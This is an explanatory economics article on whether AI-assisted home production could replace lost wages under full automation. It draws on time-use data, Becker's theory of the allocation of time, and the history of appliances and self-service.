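# Could AI-assisted home production replace wage income after automation?

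## What is home production, and what would it take to replace a wage?

Home production is the unpaid work a household does to produce goods or services for its own use. Examples include cooking dinner, washing clothes, minding one's own children, mending a tap and growing beans to eat. Economists have tried to measure it for about a century, mostly because official figures for national output leave it out. If machines came to do most paid work, many people would lose the wages they live on, but they might also own or rent AI systems and robots that made their unpaid work far more productive. Whether that could make up for the lost wages depends on what households can produce for themselves and what they now spend wages on.

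### Telling production from leisure and from paid work

Ironmonger's *Household Production and the Household Economy* defines household production as what the members of a household make for their own consumption with their own unpaid labour and their own capital, such as the kitchen, the washing machine and the car. In her 1934 book *Economics of Household Production*, the economist Margaret Reid proposed a test for which activities at home count as production. An activity is productive, she wrote, if it "might be delegated to a paid worker". Economists call this the third-person test. Cooking dinner passes because a hired cook could do it, but eating it does not. Ironing, shopping and repairing a roof also pass, while sleeping, exercising and watching a film fail.

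Some cases fit the test awkwardly. Practising the piano produces a skill but fails the test because, as Ironmonger points out, paying someone else to take the lessons would teach the pupil nothing. Reid's wording also covers only labour, so Ironmonger widens it to include anything a household could get by renting equipment, which brings in the shelter a family gets from its own house. Childcare passes, though a paid carer may be a poor substitute for a parent. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005), an expert panel's report on how the United States should account for unpaid work, acknowledges that the line is somewhat arbitrary but recommends drawing it there anyway.

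Home production must also be unpaid. In its time-use surveys, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts selling homemade crafts, looking after a rental property and holding a yard sale as work, alongside ordinary jobs. Baking a loaf for the family is home production, but baking one to sell to a neighbour is informal paid work. The distinction matters because the neighbour's money can go towards a tax bill. Someone who uses AI to run a one-person shop from home has likewise found a new source of earnings, and would have to compete with other sellers' machines to keep it.

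### How much home production people do

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives averages for 2025. Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over and asked each to describe the previous day, activity by activity. The table groups the results, and the home production total is the sum of the three rows above it.

| Average hours per day, United States, 2025 | All | Men | Women |
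|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cleaning, gardening, repairs, household paperwork | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| Shopping and obtaining services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Care of household members | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Home production, total | 3.17 | 2.55 | 3.76 |
| Paid work, including commuting and job search | 3.32 | 3.82 | 2.84 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.76 |

Americans therefore spend almost as long on home production as on paid work. The paid figure looks low because it includes weekends and people without jobs; full-time workers averaged 8.1 hours on the days they worked. The home production figure is approximate. Its shopping row includes some time that fails Reid's test, such as visits to a hairdresser or doctor. The table also leaves out time spent looking after a child while doing something else, and adults living with a child under 13 reported 5.1 hours of this a day. The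 survey has no diaries from October because a government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn.

### What it is worth, and why the answer depends on the method

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, excludes this work because no sale records it. The agency that calculates US GDP, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, values it in a separate set of accounts. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, extends these accounts to 2024. He treats the household as a firm that sells its services back to itself at no profit, so that the value of what it makes equals the cost of making it:

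value of output = RK + WL + PM

Here L is the hours worked, W the wage an hour would earn, K the stock of equipment such as cookers and cars, R the yearly cost of using it, M the materials, and P their price. For 2024 the total was about $7.5 trillion. Materials made up about $1.9 trillion of that, and the household's own hours and equipment added the remaining $5.65 trillion or so. Home production made up 30% of all consumption in 2024, and 16% of GDP when GDP is expanded to include it. Preparing meals was the largest item, at 38% of the total.

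Home production takes nearly as many hours as paid jobs but is valued at only about a fifth of the market economy. Part of the gap is real, because households use much less equipment per hour than most firms. The rest arises because the Bureau values each hour at the wage of paid household workers such as nannies. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, put that wage at $12.71 an hour in 2020 and applied it to 308 billion hours, to get $3.9 trillion of labour. In 2019, the wage was $10.93 and the hours were 300 billion. Hours therefore rose by less than 3% while their estimated value rose by 19%, and nearly all of the increase in value came from higher wages for household workers.

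The replacement wage method values an hour of work at home at what it would cost to hire somebody to do the job. Statisticians can use the pay of a specialist for each task, such as a plumber for the pipes and a cook for the meals, or the pay of a general housekeeper for everything. Specialist pay overstates the value of amateur work, because the amateur takes longer. The National Research Council's panel would correct for this by multiplying the specialist's wage by *b*, the householder's productivity relative to the specialist's. *b* is close to one for making toast but may be near zero for plumbing. It was arguably negative for a professor the panel mentions, who tried to fix a blocked toilet and ended up calling a plumber. Much of the hope for AI at home is that good step-by-step advice would raise *b*.

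The forgone wage method instead values an hour at home at what the person could have earned in that hour. It is easy to apply and describes the choice a worker faces. But it values the same steak more highly when a professor cooks it than when a cleaner does, and it requires an invented wage for people with no job.

The estimated value of home production depends heavily on the method, so any figure for its share of the economy needs to state the method used. Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household activities in Canada* puts the country's unpaid household work in 2019 at C$581.6 billion (25.2% of GDP) at replacement wages and C$860.2 billion (37.2%) at forgone wages before tax. Both figures use the same 31.6 billion hours, from Statistics Canada's yearly data, which works out at about C$18 an hour by the first method and C$27 by the second.

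### What people use a wage for

Nobody can spend these trillions as money. Ironmonger describes the household and the market as two economies that trade with each other. The household sells its labour, uses the pay to buy half-finished things such as groceries and electricity, and finishes them at home with its own time and equipment. So most home production today depends on a wage. Cooking is the clearest example. In Bridgman's accounts for 2024, home meals were worth about $2.85 trillion, and $1.48 trillion of that, a little over half, was the food that went into them. The accounts also understate what households have to buy, because they count only food, household supplies and half of motor fuel as materials, and leave out electricity and the home itself.

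Unpaid work can replace some of a household's spending more easily than the rest. Household members could do their own cooking, cleaning and simple repairs instead of paying for them. Goods are harder to replace because, although most families could bake bread or sew a curtain, they could not make an antibiotic or a phone. Housing requires land as well as labour, and unpaid work cannot produce land. Taxes must be paid in money. Insurance spreads rare, ruinous losses over thousands of households, which no household can do alone.

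Home production provides meals, clean rooms and repaired taps, but no cash. A household can sell its surplus vegetables, but Ironmonger notes that the work then becomes market production. Home production can therefore reduce how much money a household needs, but the money it still needs must come from another source.

Apart from wages, savings and loans, a household's money comes mainly from capital income and transfers. Capital income is income from owning things, such as dividends, interest and rent. Transfers are payments that do not depend on current work, such as pensions, benefits or a basic income (a regular payment to everyone). A retired couple with a paid-off house, a pension and a vegetable garden already lives without wages. Replacing a wage is harder for a household with few assets and small transfers, because home production would have to close most of the gap.

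Full automation would put many households in that position. Here the term means that machines can do every paid task at least as cheaply as people. People might keep some work because customers prefer a human, but a worker whose task a machine does for a dollar could not expect to earn much more than a dollar for it. This would also lower the valuations above. The forgone wage of an hour at home would fall with wages in general, and the replacement wage would fall towards the cost of hiring a machine. In the account, home production could shrink to a small fraction of $5.65 trillion while families ate the same dinners. The dollar value of unpaid work today is therefore a poor guide to how well it would support people who had nothing else.

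### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that home production could "replace" a wage can mean three different things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

In the weakest sense, replacing a wage with home production means cutting bills. A household cooks instead of ordering in, or repairs its washing machine with an AI system's help instead of paying a call-out fee. It still has an income but can live on a smaller one. Households already do this routinely, and the only open question is how much further AI and robots could take it.

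In the strongest sense, replacing a wage means that the household keeps its former standard of living, eating, travelling, keeping warm and getting medical care as well as it did before. To do this, home production has to provide substitutes for paid services and free up enough of any other income to buy everything the household cannot make.

Bare survival without a wage is more ambitious than trimming bills and less ambitious than matching the old standard of living, but it is a different kind of task from either. It means having enough food, water, warmth, shelter and basic medicine to stay alive and reasonably healthy. The purchases that a household's own labour replaces most easily, such as restaurant meals and cleaning, are the ones a poor household has already given up. Its remaining needs are mostly food, fuel and a place to live, for which materials and land matter more than time.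 National accounts partly reflect this difference. By convention, they count only services as home production, while food that a farm family grows and eats is already part of GDP. The 3.17 hours a day in the time survey go overwhelmingly to last steps such as cooking and cleaning, with very little spent producing the basics from scratch. Evidence that people save money by doing more at home therefore supports the claim about trimming bills, but doesn't show that they could survive on home production.

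All this is conditional, because mass wage loss has not happened. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it fell that month partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Employers also shed 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. These are signs of weak hiring, but the economy is still far from one in which most people cannot sell their labour.

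There are three answers to whether home production could replace wages in such an economy. The optimistic one is yes, because AI would supply the skill and robots the labour, so a household could make most of what its wages used to buy. The sceptical one is no, because the household would still have to buy groceries, materials, energy and machines, and home production brings in no money to pay for them. The third is that households could manage it, but only by relying on the few companies that sell the AI models, robots and energy, so they would depend on a supplier instead of an employer.

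## How does a household choose between making and buying?

Households already choose between making and buying, and the choice depends on time as well as money. The standard account is Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965). Economists had usually treated firms as producers and households as consumers. Becker instead treated the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time to make the things they want, such as a meal or a clean shirt.

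### The full price of a meal

Suppose a restaurant will deliver a dinner for $20. The same dinner made at home takes $5 of groceries and one hour of cooking and washing up. Eating takes equally long either way, so it drops out. Becker's full price adds the value of the time to the money:

full price = money cost + (hours needed × value of an hour)

For someone whose time is worth $10 an hour, the home dinner has a full price of $15, and cooking is the better deal. At $25 an hour the full price is $30, and ordering in is better. The two options tie at $15 an hour. In general:

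break-even value of an hour = (price of buying − money cost of making) ÷ extra hours that making takes

If a machine cuts the hour of cooking to 15 minutes, the household saves the same $15 in a quarter of the time, so cooking is worthwhile for anyone who values their time at less than $60 an hour. Someone who values an hour at $40 would start cooking instead of ordering in once they had the machine.

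Cooking for several people has the same effect as the machine. If dinner for four costs $20 in groceries and still takes one hour, while four restaurant dinners cost $80, the break-even value of an hour is again $60. *Exploring the Returns to Scale in Food Preparation* offers this explanation for the finding that larger households buy more ingredients and fewer prepared foods, and spend more time cooking.

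Buying can take time too. If fetching the dinner takes half an hour, cooking by hand takes only half an hour longer, and the break-even value doubles to $30. With the machine, cooking is quicker than the trip, so it is the better choice at any wage. Becker explained the decline of the barber's shave this way. Shaves went from an important part of barbers' sales in the 1920s to a negligible part by the 1950s because safety and electric razors saved men the journey and the queue.

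### One budget for time and money

Becker also combined the household's two limits, its money and its hours, into a single budget that he called full income. Heckman (2014), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, writes it as:

full income = wT + V

w is the wage, T is all the time available, including hours not worked for pay, and V is income from other sources. Someone with 100 usable hours a week, a wage of $12 an hour after tax and $100 a week from savings has a full income of $1,300 a week. If they work 40 hours, they receive $580 of that in cash. The other $720 is the pay they forgo by using the remaining 60 hours for everything else, including cooking.

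At $12 an hour the home dinner has a full price of $17, so this person cooks. Tax is part of the reason. Suppose the $12 is what remains of a $16 wage after a 25% income tax. The hour of cooking saves $15, which is more than the $12 the worker keeps but less than the $16 the employer pays. Home cooking isn't taxed, so an income tax encourages it. Becker argued more generally that a higher income tax pushes people towards consumption that takes more time. Taxes on restaurant meals also encourage cooking. For a person with no earnings, only the taxes on purchases matter.

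Valuing an hour at the wage is a simplification, since few people can sell exactly one more hour whenever they like. Becker roughly estimated that commuters valued their time at about 40% of their average hourly earnings, though he suspected that errors in his assumptions might explain the low figure. *Full price elasticities and the value of time*, which matches French household budget surveys with time-use surveys, also finds that an hour is on average worth less than the after-tax wage. People therefore have reason to cook more than their pay alone would suggest. At 40%, someone who earns $30 an hour would value the hour spent cooking at $12 and make dinner.

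### Work at home and leisure

Becker's theory treats cooking and watching television alike, as uses of time and goods. In 1977 the economist Reuben Gronau classed cooking as work at home and watching television as leisure, using a distinction close to Reid's third-person test.

Gronau assumed that bought and home-made goods are perfect substitutes, and that each extra hour of work at home produces less than the one before. Suppose an hour spent cooking dinner saves $15, an hour baking bread saves $8 and an hour darning socks saves $3. Someone who earns $12 an hour cooks dinner but buys bread and replaces worn-out socks. If the wage fell to $6, baking would also be worth doing. Someone with no job keeps taking on tasks until the next one would save less than an hour of leisure is worth to them.

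When people who can choose their paid hours get extra money from other sources, they take more leisure but do the same amount of home production, because their wage still determines which tasks are worth doing at home. People without jobs have no wage to compare against. Extra money makes them less willing to darn socks to save $3, so they do less at home. A generous basic income in an economy without wages would therefore reduce home production, because fewer people would need to do it.

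The weak point in both models is that they treat work at home only as a cost. Heckman notes that the economists Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter criticized Becker's model for placing no value on the time itself, even when a parent spends it with a child. In the dinner example, someone who would pay $4 for the pleasure of an hour's cooking will cook until an hour of their time is worth $19 elsewhere, instead of $15, while someone who hates cooking will stop well below $15.

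### How readily households switch

Real households do not flip from restaurants to home cooking at one exact wage. They buy a ready-made sauce, or cook on some nights and order in on others. Economists summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of goods to time when the cost of time relative to goods changes by 1%. Khitarishvili, Rios Avila and Kim (2015), in *Direct Estimates of Food and Eating Production Function Parameters for 2004–12*, use the usual equation:

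ln(X/T) = α + σ ln w

X is spending on food, T is the hours spent preparing it, w is the value of an hour, α is a constant and σ is the elasticity. If σ is large, a small fall in the value of time leads people to cook much more at home.

*Life-Cycle Prices and Production* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) gives the best-known estimate of how readily households substitute their own time for purchased food, an elasticity of about 1.8. At that elasticity, halving the value of an hour cuts food spending per hour of home work by about 71%. The paper infers the value of time from shopping instead of assuming that it equals the wage. Records of scanned purchases showed that households pay different prices for identical products in the same city, and that doubling the frequency of shopping lowers the price of a good by 7 to 10%. A sensible shopper stops when another trip would save no more than the time is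 worth, so the saving on the last trip gives a value for the time. The paper estimates the elasticity by comparing that value with how much time people spent on food at home.

Some other estimates are far lower. Khitarishvili and colleagues matched a time-use survey to a spending survey and valued time at a predicted wage. They estimated about 0.5 for preparing food, and earlier estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.75. At 0.5, halving the value of an hour cuts spending per hour by only 29%. Nevo and Wong (2015), however, estimated 1.7 in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Time and Market Goods*, based on how Americans changed their shopping in the recession that began in 2007. That is weaker support for 1.8 than it looks, because their standard error of 0.5 leaves a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, and because they used the same kind of scanner data as Aguiar and Hurst and also inferred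 the value of time from shopping.

The studies probably disagree in large part because they value an hour differently. A wage is a poor measure of the value of time for people who cannot choose their hours, and using it tends to pull the estimate down. The shopping method avoids that problem but assumes that people weigh up their trips sensibly. It seems the better guide for people without jobs, because they have no wage to observe.

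Whether the true elasticity is above or below one determines how people use a time-saving machine. If the machine makes each hour of home work as productive as four hours used to be, the same theory implies that spending per hour changes by a factor of 4 raised to the power (1 − σ). At 1.8, spending per hour falls by two-thirds, so the household shifts from purchases towards its own work. At 0.5, spending per hour doubles, because the household uses the machine mainly to spend less time cooking. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) has a similar dividing line in its model of time spent online, where greater efficiency can draw people into "luxurious" activities but tends to reduce the time they spend on necessities. In the cooking case, the household's own work becomes more important relative to its purchases at either elasticity, and only the hours it works differ.

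In *Home Production, Consumption, and Labor Supply*, Aguiar and Hurst (2009) trace the high elasticity for food to the option of buying meals that other people have prepared. The estimate therefore describes how readily people swap ready-made food for ingredients and effort, but it cannot describe how a household would manage without ingredients. Taken literally, the standard equation with an elasticity above one implies that a household could make dinner from time alone.

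### When the wage falls to zero

Suppose the person on $12 an hour loses the job, and no employer will pay for their time. Full income falls from $1,300 a week to $100, because wT drops to zero and only V is left. The full price of the home dinner falls from $17 to $5 while the restaurant still charges $20, so the advantage of cooking grows from $3 to $15.

A home dinner still requires $5 of groceries. A household with $100 a week can buy five restaurant dinners or the groceries for twenty home dinners, so home production makes its remaining income go four times as far. This is a large gain for a household that has some income, but a person with no other income can't buy the groceries.

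The time-saving machine also no longer saves money, because nobody will pay for the hours it frees. If it adds $1 to a $5 dinner for its purchase and electricity, the $100 buys only sixteen dinners instead of twenty. Machines that save labour at home are worth most to people with high wages. A household with plenty of time and little cash gains more from technology that cuts its bills, such as advice that lets it repair a broken cooker it would otherwise have to replace.

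This overstates the case a little, because people have other uses for their time even when it has no market price. A parent with two small children may have no time to cook. A person with a bad back may be unable to do the work at all, and a machine that does it would replace a service they now have to buy.

The source of a household's income also affects its choice. Becker pointed out that higher earnings push people towards buying, because their time becomes more valuable, and that income from property has no such effect. If a government replaced this worker's lost $480 a week in full, the household would have the same cash as before, but the full price of its home dinner would fall from $17 to $5, giving it good reason to cook more. An increase in home production after people lose their wages is therefore not in itself a sign of hardship.

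### When restaurants get the same machine

The example so far assumes that the restaurant still charges $20 for a delivered dinner. But restaurants can buy cooking machines too, and if employers no longer need people in offices and warehouses, they probably won't need many in kitchens. If automation lowers the price of the delivered dinner to $7, cooking at home saves only $2.

The table leaves out the cost of the home machine itself.

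| Who has the machine | Bought dinner | Groceries | Cooking time | Cooking pays if an hour is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 | $5 | 1 hour | $15 |
| Only the household | $20 | $5 | 15 minutes | $60 |
| Only the restaurant | $7 | $5 | 1 hour | $2 |
| Both | $7 | $5 | 15 minutes | $8 |

When both the household and the seller use the machine, the break-even value of time is lower than it was before either had it. Someone who still earns $12 an hour and used to cook by hand would now order in, because even with the machine a home dinner has a full price of $8, more than the bought dinner.

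A household that cooks its own meal pays for the ingredients but avoids the rest of the restaurant's price, much of which is for other people's labour. Once machines make that labour cheap, doing the work at home saves little. Full automation would therefore give people far more time for home production but reduce the money it saves.

A person living on $100 a week still benefits from the fall in restaurant prices, because the money now buys fourteen restaurant dinners instead of five. It buys the ingredients for twenty dinners cooked at home, which is 1.4 times as many as restaurants now provide, compared with four times as many before. If automation also halved the price of groceries, the same $100 would buy the ingredients for forty dinners. Cheaper market goods could therefore help this person more than any improvement in home cooking.

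Better home technology increases home production when the full price of making something falls by more than the price of buying it. This is most likely when the equipment is small and cheap, as razors are, and when buying would mean a journey or a wait. It also helps if the household can use the equipment often. A cooking machine that costs $3,650, lasts five years and makes one dinner a day adds $2 to each dinner, which eliminates the saving in the last row of the table.

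Large producers gain more than households from the same technology when they can use it better, for instance by keeping a machine busy all day. Becker thought that productivity had probably risen faster in paid work than at home, because of the division of labour and economies of scale. *Trends in hours and economic growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2008) models how such uneven growth moves work between home and market, and the model fits the complete shift of farming and manufacturing out of American homes. Services have moved in both directions. In *Scale and the Origins of Structural Change*, Buera and Kaboski distinguish factories, service firms and homes mainly by the scale at which each produces, and in their model some services move to the market and later return home.

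Differences in skill have also led households to buy rather than make. Buera and Kaboski argue in *The Rise of the Service Economy* that people want more skilled services as they grow richer, and that home production declines because skills are so specialised. Few families include a dentist, an electrician and a tax adviser. Good AI advice could weaken the market's advantage in skill, but it would not reduce its advantage in scale.

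Large buyers may also pay less for their materials. If the restaurant bought its ingredients wholesale for $3 and sold dinner for $4.50, eating there would be cheaper than cooking with $5 of groceries, even for someone whose time was worth nothing.

When competition is weak, home production limits what sellers of finished goods can charge. Suppose one chain owned every automated kitchen in a city and tried to charge $20 for a dinner that households could cook for $5. It could not charge much more than $5 plus whatever people would pay to avoid cooking. Home production does not protect households from high grocery prices in the same way.

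## What moved work between the home and the market in the past?

If households choose between making and buying by comparing full prices, work should move between the home and the market whenever the price of machines, energy or hired labour changes. Over the past two centuries, it has moved in both directions. Factories took over the production of most goods that families once made, and very little of that work returned to the home. Services such as laundry and local transport also moved to the market, but many returned once households could buy their own small machines.

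### Factories took over the making of goods

Families once made much of their own cloth, clothing, bread, soap, candles and beer. Textile work was the first to leave the home, over more than a century, as Buera and Kaboski trace in an early version of their paper on scale. Mills mechanised the spinning, bleaching and printing of cotton relatively early, but weaving stayed in the home until the power loom arrived in the 1820s. Wool-combing machines came only in the middle of the century, and people made linen by hand for even longer. Large food-processing plants followed in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The average American manufacturing firm grew from nine workers in 1850 to 63 in 1950.

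Some of the work that left the home was already done for pay. Many weavers in Britain worked at home for merchants, who supplied the yarn and paid for the finished cloth. When weaving moved to factories, those families lost a source of income as well as a chore.

Living without a wage was also common. According to the historian Steven Ruggles, cited in *Gendered Change* (Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo, 2024), wage work that could support a whole household was rare in the United States before 1900. More than half of Americans lived on farms until 1850, and more than a third still did in 1900. But these families had land and sold part of what they grew, so they lived from a family business as well as from home production. Diaries from the 1920s show that the typical farm homemaker did about 15.5 hours of farm work a week in addition to housework. By the 1950s, she did 7.5 hours.

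### Laundry, cleaning and transport went out and came back

Steam-powered commercial laundries appeared in the United States in the 1860s, and by the 1920s almost every urban neighbourhood had one. Other households, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress. *Less Work For Mother?*, an article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan in Invention & Technology, describes how both lost their customers to the electric washing machine. By 1941, 52% of American households owned one or could use one in their building. A one-time purchase seemed more sensible than paying a laundry every week because the housewife's own labour cost no cash.

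Household service followed a similar pattern. The United States had 1,851,000 household servants in 1910 and 1,411,000 in 1920, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million, so the number of servants per 1,000 households fell from about 91 to 58. Laws restricting immigration then cut off the main supply of new servants in the 1920s. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid, partly because it would never ask for higher wages. In better-off homes, the wife now did the cleaning herself with the machine.

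Paid household help partly returned after about 1980, more often as cleaners, nannies and carers than as live-in maids. *The Macrosociology of Paid Domestic Labor* (Milkman, Reese and Roth, 1998) compared large American metropolitan areas in 1990 and found that domestic workers made up a larger share of employed women where incomes were more unequal. Well-paid households can easily hire help when others will work for much lower pay.

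The car brought transport and delivery into the household. By 1930 Americans had about 26 million cars for 30 million households. Because customers with cars would fetch their own goods, many shops dropped delivery, especially during the Depression. Doctors stopped making house calls for the same reason. Cowan quotes a 1974 estimate that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

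Shops also shifted some of their clerks' work to customers. When Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly grocery in Memphis in 1916, shoppers took goods from the shelves instead of handing a list to an assistant, so the store needed fewer staff and could charge less. Similarly, people who do their own repairs buy paint and tools but supply the labour themselves instead of paying a tradesman. Much of the building trade consists of small jobs like these, which Buera and Kaboski regard as realistic candidates for home production.

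The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny called this pattern the self-service economy in *After Industrial Society?* (1978). He argued that households were often buying goods and providing the service themselves, for example by driving a car instead of taking the train, or using a washing machine instead of a laundry, whereas many writers of the time expected richer societies to spend ever more on services. As industry becomes more productive, wages rise across the whole economy, so a laundry has to pay its staff more even if they wash no more shirts per hour. Meanwhile, factories make washing machines more cheaply. Hiring someone therefore becomes more expensive relative to buying a machine, and households switch to the machine.

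### Why small machines come home and factories do not

Buera and Kaboski give a rule for when a household buys a service instead of performing it at home with modern equipment. It buys when

μ × p × q × (1 − 1/n) > 1 − γ

Here p × q is the cost of the equipment, and n is the number of households that one set of equipment could serve. A firm spreads the cost over all n households, so each household that buys the service avoids the fraction 1 − 1/n of it. The term μ is how much an extra dollar matters to the household, and it falls as the household gets richer. The right-hand side, 1 − γ, is what the household loses by accepting the firm's version, which may come at the wrong time or in the wrong form.

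Suppose a washing machine costs $1,000 and a laundry can share it among 50 households. Using the laundry saves each household $980 in equipment. If washing on its own schedule is worth $300 to a family over the machine's life, the family uses the laundry. If the machine's price falls to $200, the laundry saves the family only $196, which is less than $300, so the family buys its own machine even though the laundry is as efficient as before.

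The same rule explains why manufacturing stayed out of the home. A steel or cotton mill costs so much and serves so many customers that no plausible rise in income would lead a family to buy one. Buera and Kaboski assume this in their model rather than derive it, but the historical record supports the assumption so far.

Buera and Kaboski estimate that 75% of the American service industries that declined between 1950 and 2000 are examples of work moving back into the home. Railways and buses lost passengers to the car, neighbourhood food shops and ice deliveries lost trade to the refrigerator, and cinemas lost some of theirs to television. The evidence that these machines caused the declines is mostly that each service shrank as the matching machine spread, and the long-run data cover only the United States. Buera and Kaboski call the evidence suggestive.

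The model also values an hour of work equally in the home and in the laundry, so only equipment costs and convenience determine where the work happens. This leaves out a difference that Gershuny's account depends on. In practice, a household that uses a laundry pays for its wages, taxes and profit, and avoids all of them by doing the washing itself.

### Did appliances free women's time?

Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, argue that appliances did much to free American women for paid jobs. In 1890 only 24% of houses had running water, and the average household carried about 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. In 1945 and 1946 the federal Rural Electrification Administration supervised a test with 12 farm wives and published the results for one of them, a Mrs Verett. Washing 38 pounds of laundry took her about 4 hours without electricity and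 41 minutes with it. Ironing it fell from 4.5 hours to 1.75, so the whole job went about three and a half times as fast. One woman's results, from an agency whose purpose was to spread electricity, are weak evidence for the average home. However, she already had a petrol-driven washing machine, and the gain over a scrubboard would have been larger.

To estimate the effect on employment, Greenwood and colleagues built a model based on Becker's theory. Each household decides when to buy a set of appliances whose price falls every year, and whether the wife should take a job. Rich households buy first. With both cheaper appliances and a narrowing pay gap between women and men, the share of married women in paid work in the model rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Cheaper appliances alone account for 28 of those points, and the narrower pay gap alone accounts for 10. The other 13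 come from the two together, because better pay attracts more women into jobs once housework takes less time.

The main version of the model comes close to assuming the point in dispute, because adopting appliances cuts a household's housework to a fixed, lower number of hours. Households can't choose to do more, such as washing the sheets more often. When a second version lets them choose their hours, appliances produce slightly more than half of the observed rise in employment. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* tests the idea on census records by comparing married women in 1960 and 1970. It uses appliance ownership among single women in the same state to separate the effect of owning appliances from the effect of having a job that pays for them. It attributes about 40% of the rise in married women's employment during the 1960s to appliances, which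 leaves more than half to other causes.

Sceptics point to the hours people recorded. In *Time Spent in Housework*, a 1974 Scientific American article, the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that women without paid jobs spent as long on housework as women had 50 years before. Her early figures came from week-long diaries that the US Department of Agriculture had collected, mostly from middle-class farm and village women. In a 1926 article quoted in the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*, Hildegarde Kneeland, who ran the project, put the average at slightly over 51 hours a week.

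Cowan explains how machines could save effort without saving hours. Housewives took over some work from laundresses, servants and delivery men, and the rest of the added work came from higher standards. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers began to change their underwear daily instead of weekly. By the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

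In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, Ramey (2009) joined early time diaries to modern surveys and weighted them to represent men, children, and women with and without jobs. She found that women's weekly hours fell modestly before 1965 and more after it, while men's rose by 13 over the century. Averaged over the whole population, home production rose slightly. Aguiar and Hurst compared diaries collected in five rounds between 1965 and 2005. Over that period, non-retired women's home production fell by nearly 11 hours a week and men's rose by 3.5. Men's childcare, which Aguiar and Hurst count separately, rose by another 1.8 hours.

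| Estimate | Whose hours | What it counts | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues, from the economist Stanley Lebergott | Average household | Meals, laundry, cleaning | 58 in 1900, 18 in 1975 |
| Cowan | Full-time housewives | All housework, with varying definitions | 50 to 60 in the 1920s and in 1980 |
| Ramey | Women of working age | All home production | Down 6 from 1900 to 1965, down 12 more by 2005 |
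| Ngai and colleagues | Women | Chores and childcare | About 40 until 1960, about 15 by 2019 |
| Aguiar and Hurst | Women of working age, not retired | Cooking, cleaning, shopping and similar | Down nearly 11 from 1965 to 2005 |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences in coverage. Lebergott's figures cover only the tasks that appliances helped with most. Before 1950, the series that Ngai and colleagues use relies mainly on data on rural homemakers. Its final figure is well below the 26 hours a week that American women reported for all home production in 2025 and closer to the 17 hours they spent on cooking, cleaning, repairs and household paperwork, so it probably omits a lot of shopping and care.

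The estimates also cover different groups of women. Vanek and Cowan looked at full-time housewives, who became a smaller and less typical group. Cowan estimates that women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours of housework a week. If housewives did 55 hours and neither group's hours changed, a rise in the share of wives with jobs from 25% to 50%, roughly what happened between 1950 and 1980, would cut the average for all wives from 50 hours to 45, while the average for housewives would stay at 55.

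Changes in who had a job explain only part of the decline. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) matched more than 93% of the women who kept the original Department of Agriculture diaries to census records, then compared their diaries with later ones kept by rural women. Time spent cooking and cleaning fell steadily over 85 years, while time spent on childcare and shopping rose enough to offset part of the fall. Most of the change came from women with similar families and employment behaving differently, which Gershuny and Harms attribute partly to labour-saving machines.

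Vanek's claim therefore fails for cooking and cleaning, but she and Cowan were right that total hours fell far less than you would expect from the machines' speed. Before about 1965, families took much of the gain as cleaner clothes and larger, tidier houses. Later they took more of it as shorter hours of housework, though mainly women with jobs cut their hours. According to survey figures that Greenwood and colleagues cite, wives with jobs reduced their housework from 20.2 hours a week in 1976 to 15.9 in 1988, while wives without jobs reduced theirs only from 34.0 to 32.2.

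Some of the largest time savings in housework came from products that nobody could make at home. Cowan notes that nursing sick relatives may once have been the most time-consuming part of housework. Someone with pneumonia could be in bed for six months, and a child with measles could need a month of care. Vaccines and antibiotics removed most of that work.

### Services moved to the market as women took jobs

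Ngai and colleagues, who count unpaid work on family farms as market work, estimate that American women did about 15 hours of market work a week in 1940 and about 28 in recent years. Services account for the entire increase. As women spent more time in paid work, families bought more of the meals, care and cleaning that women had provided at home, and many of the new jobs were in those services.

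Ngai and colleagues attribute the shift of work from home to market mainly to faster productivity growth in service firms than in homes. But in their simulation, that difference and the decline of manufacturing together account for only about a quarter of the rise in women's market hours after 1950. The rest came from changes within industries, such as weaker barriers to hiring women and less need for physical strength.

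The average American service establishment also grew, employing 70% more people in 1998 than in 1947. Buera and Kaboski found that service growth occurred mainly in industries whose establishments became larger. An industry whose establishments doubled in size between 1959 and 1998 increased its share of the national wage bill by about half a percentage point more than one whose establishments stayed the same size. The result barely changed when they allowed for how many graduates each industry employed. In *The Rise of Services*, Buera, Kaboski and Zhao (2019) attribute the growth of services mainly to larger scale, demand for more skilled work and technology that favours skilled workers. Health care has all of these features, and household machines have not moved hospital work into the home.

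### The conditions that brought work home

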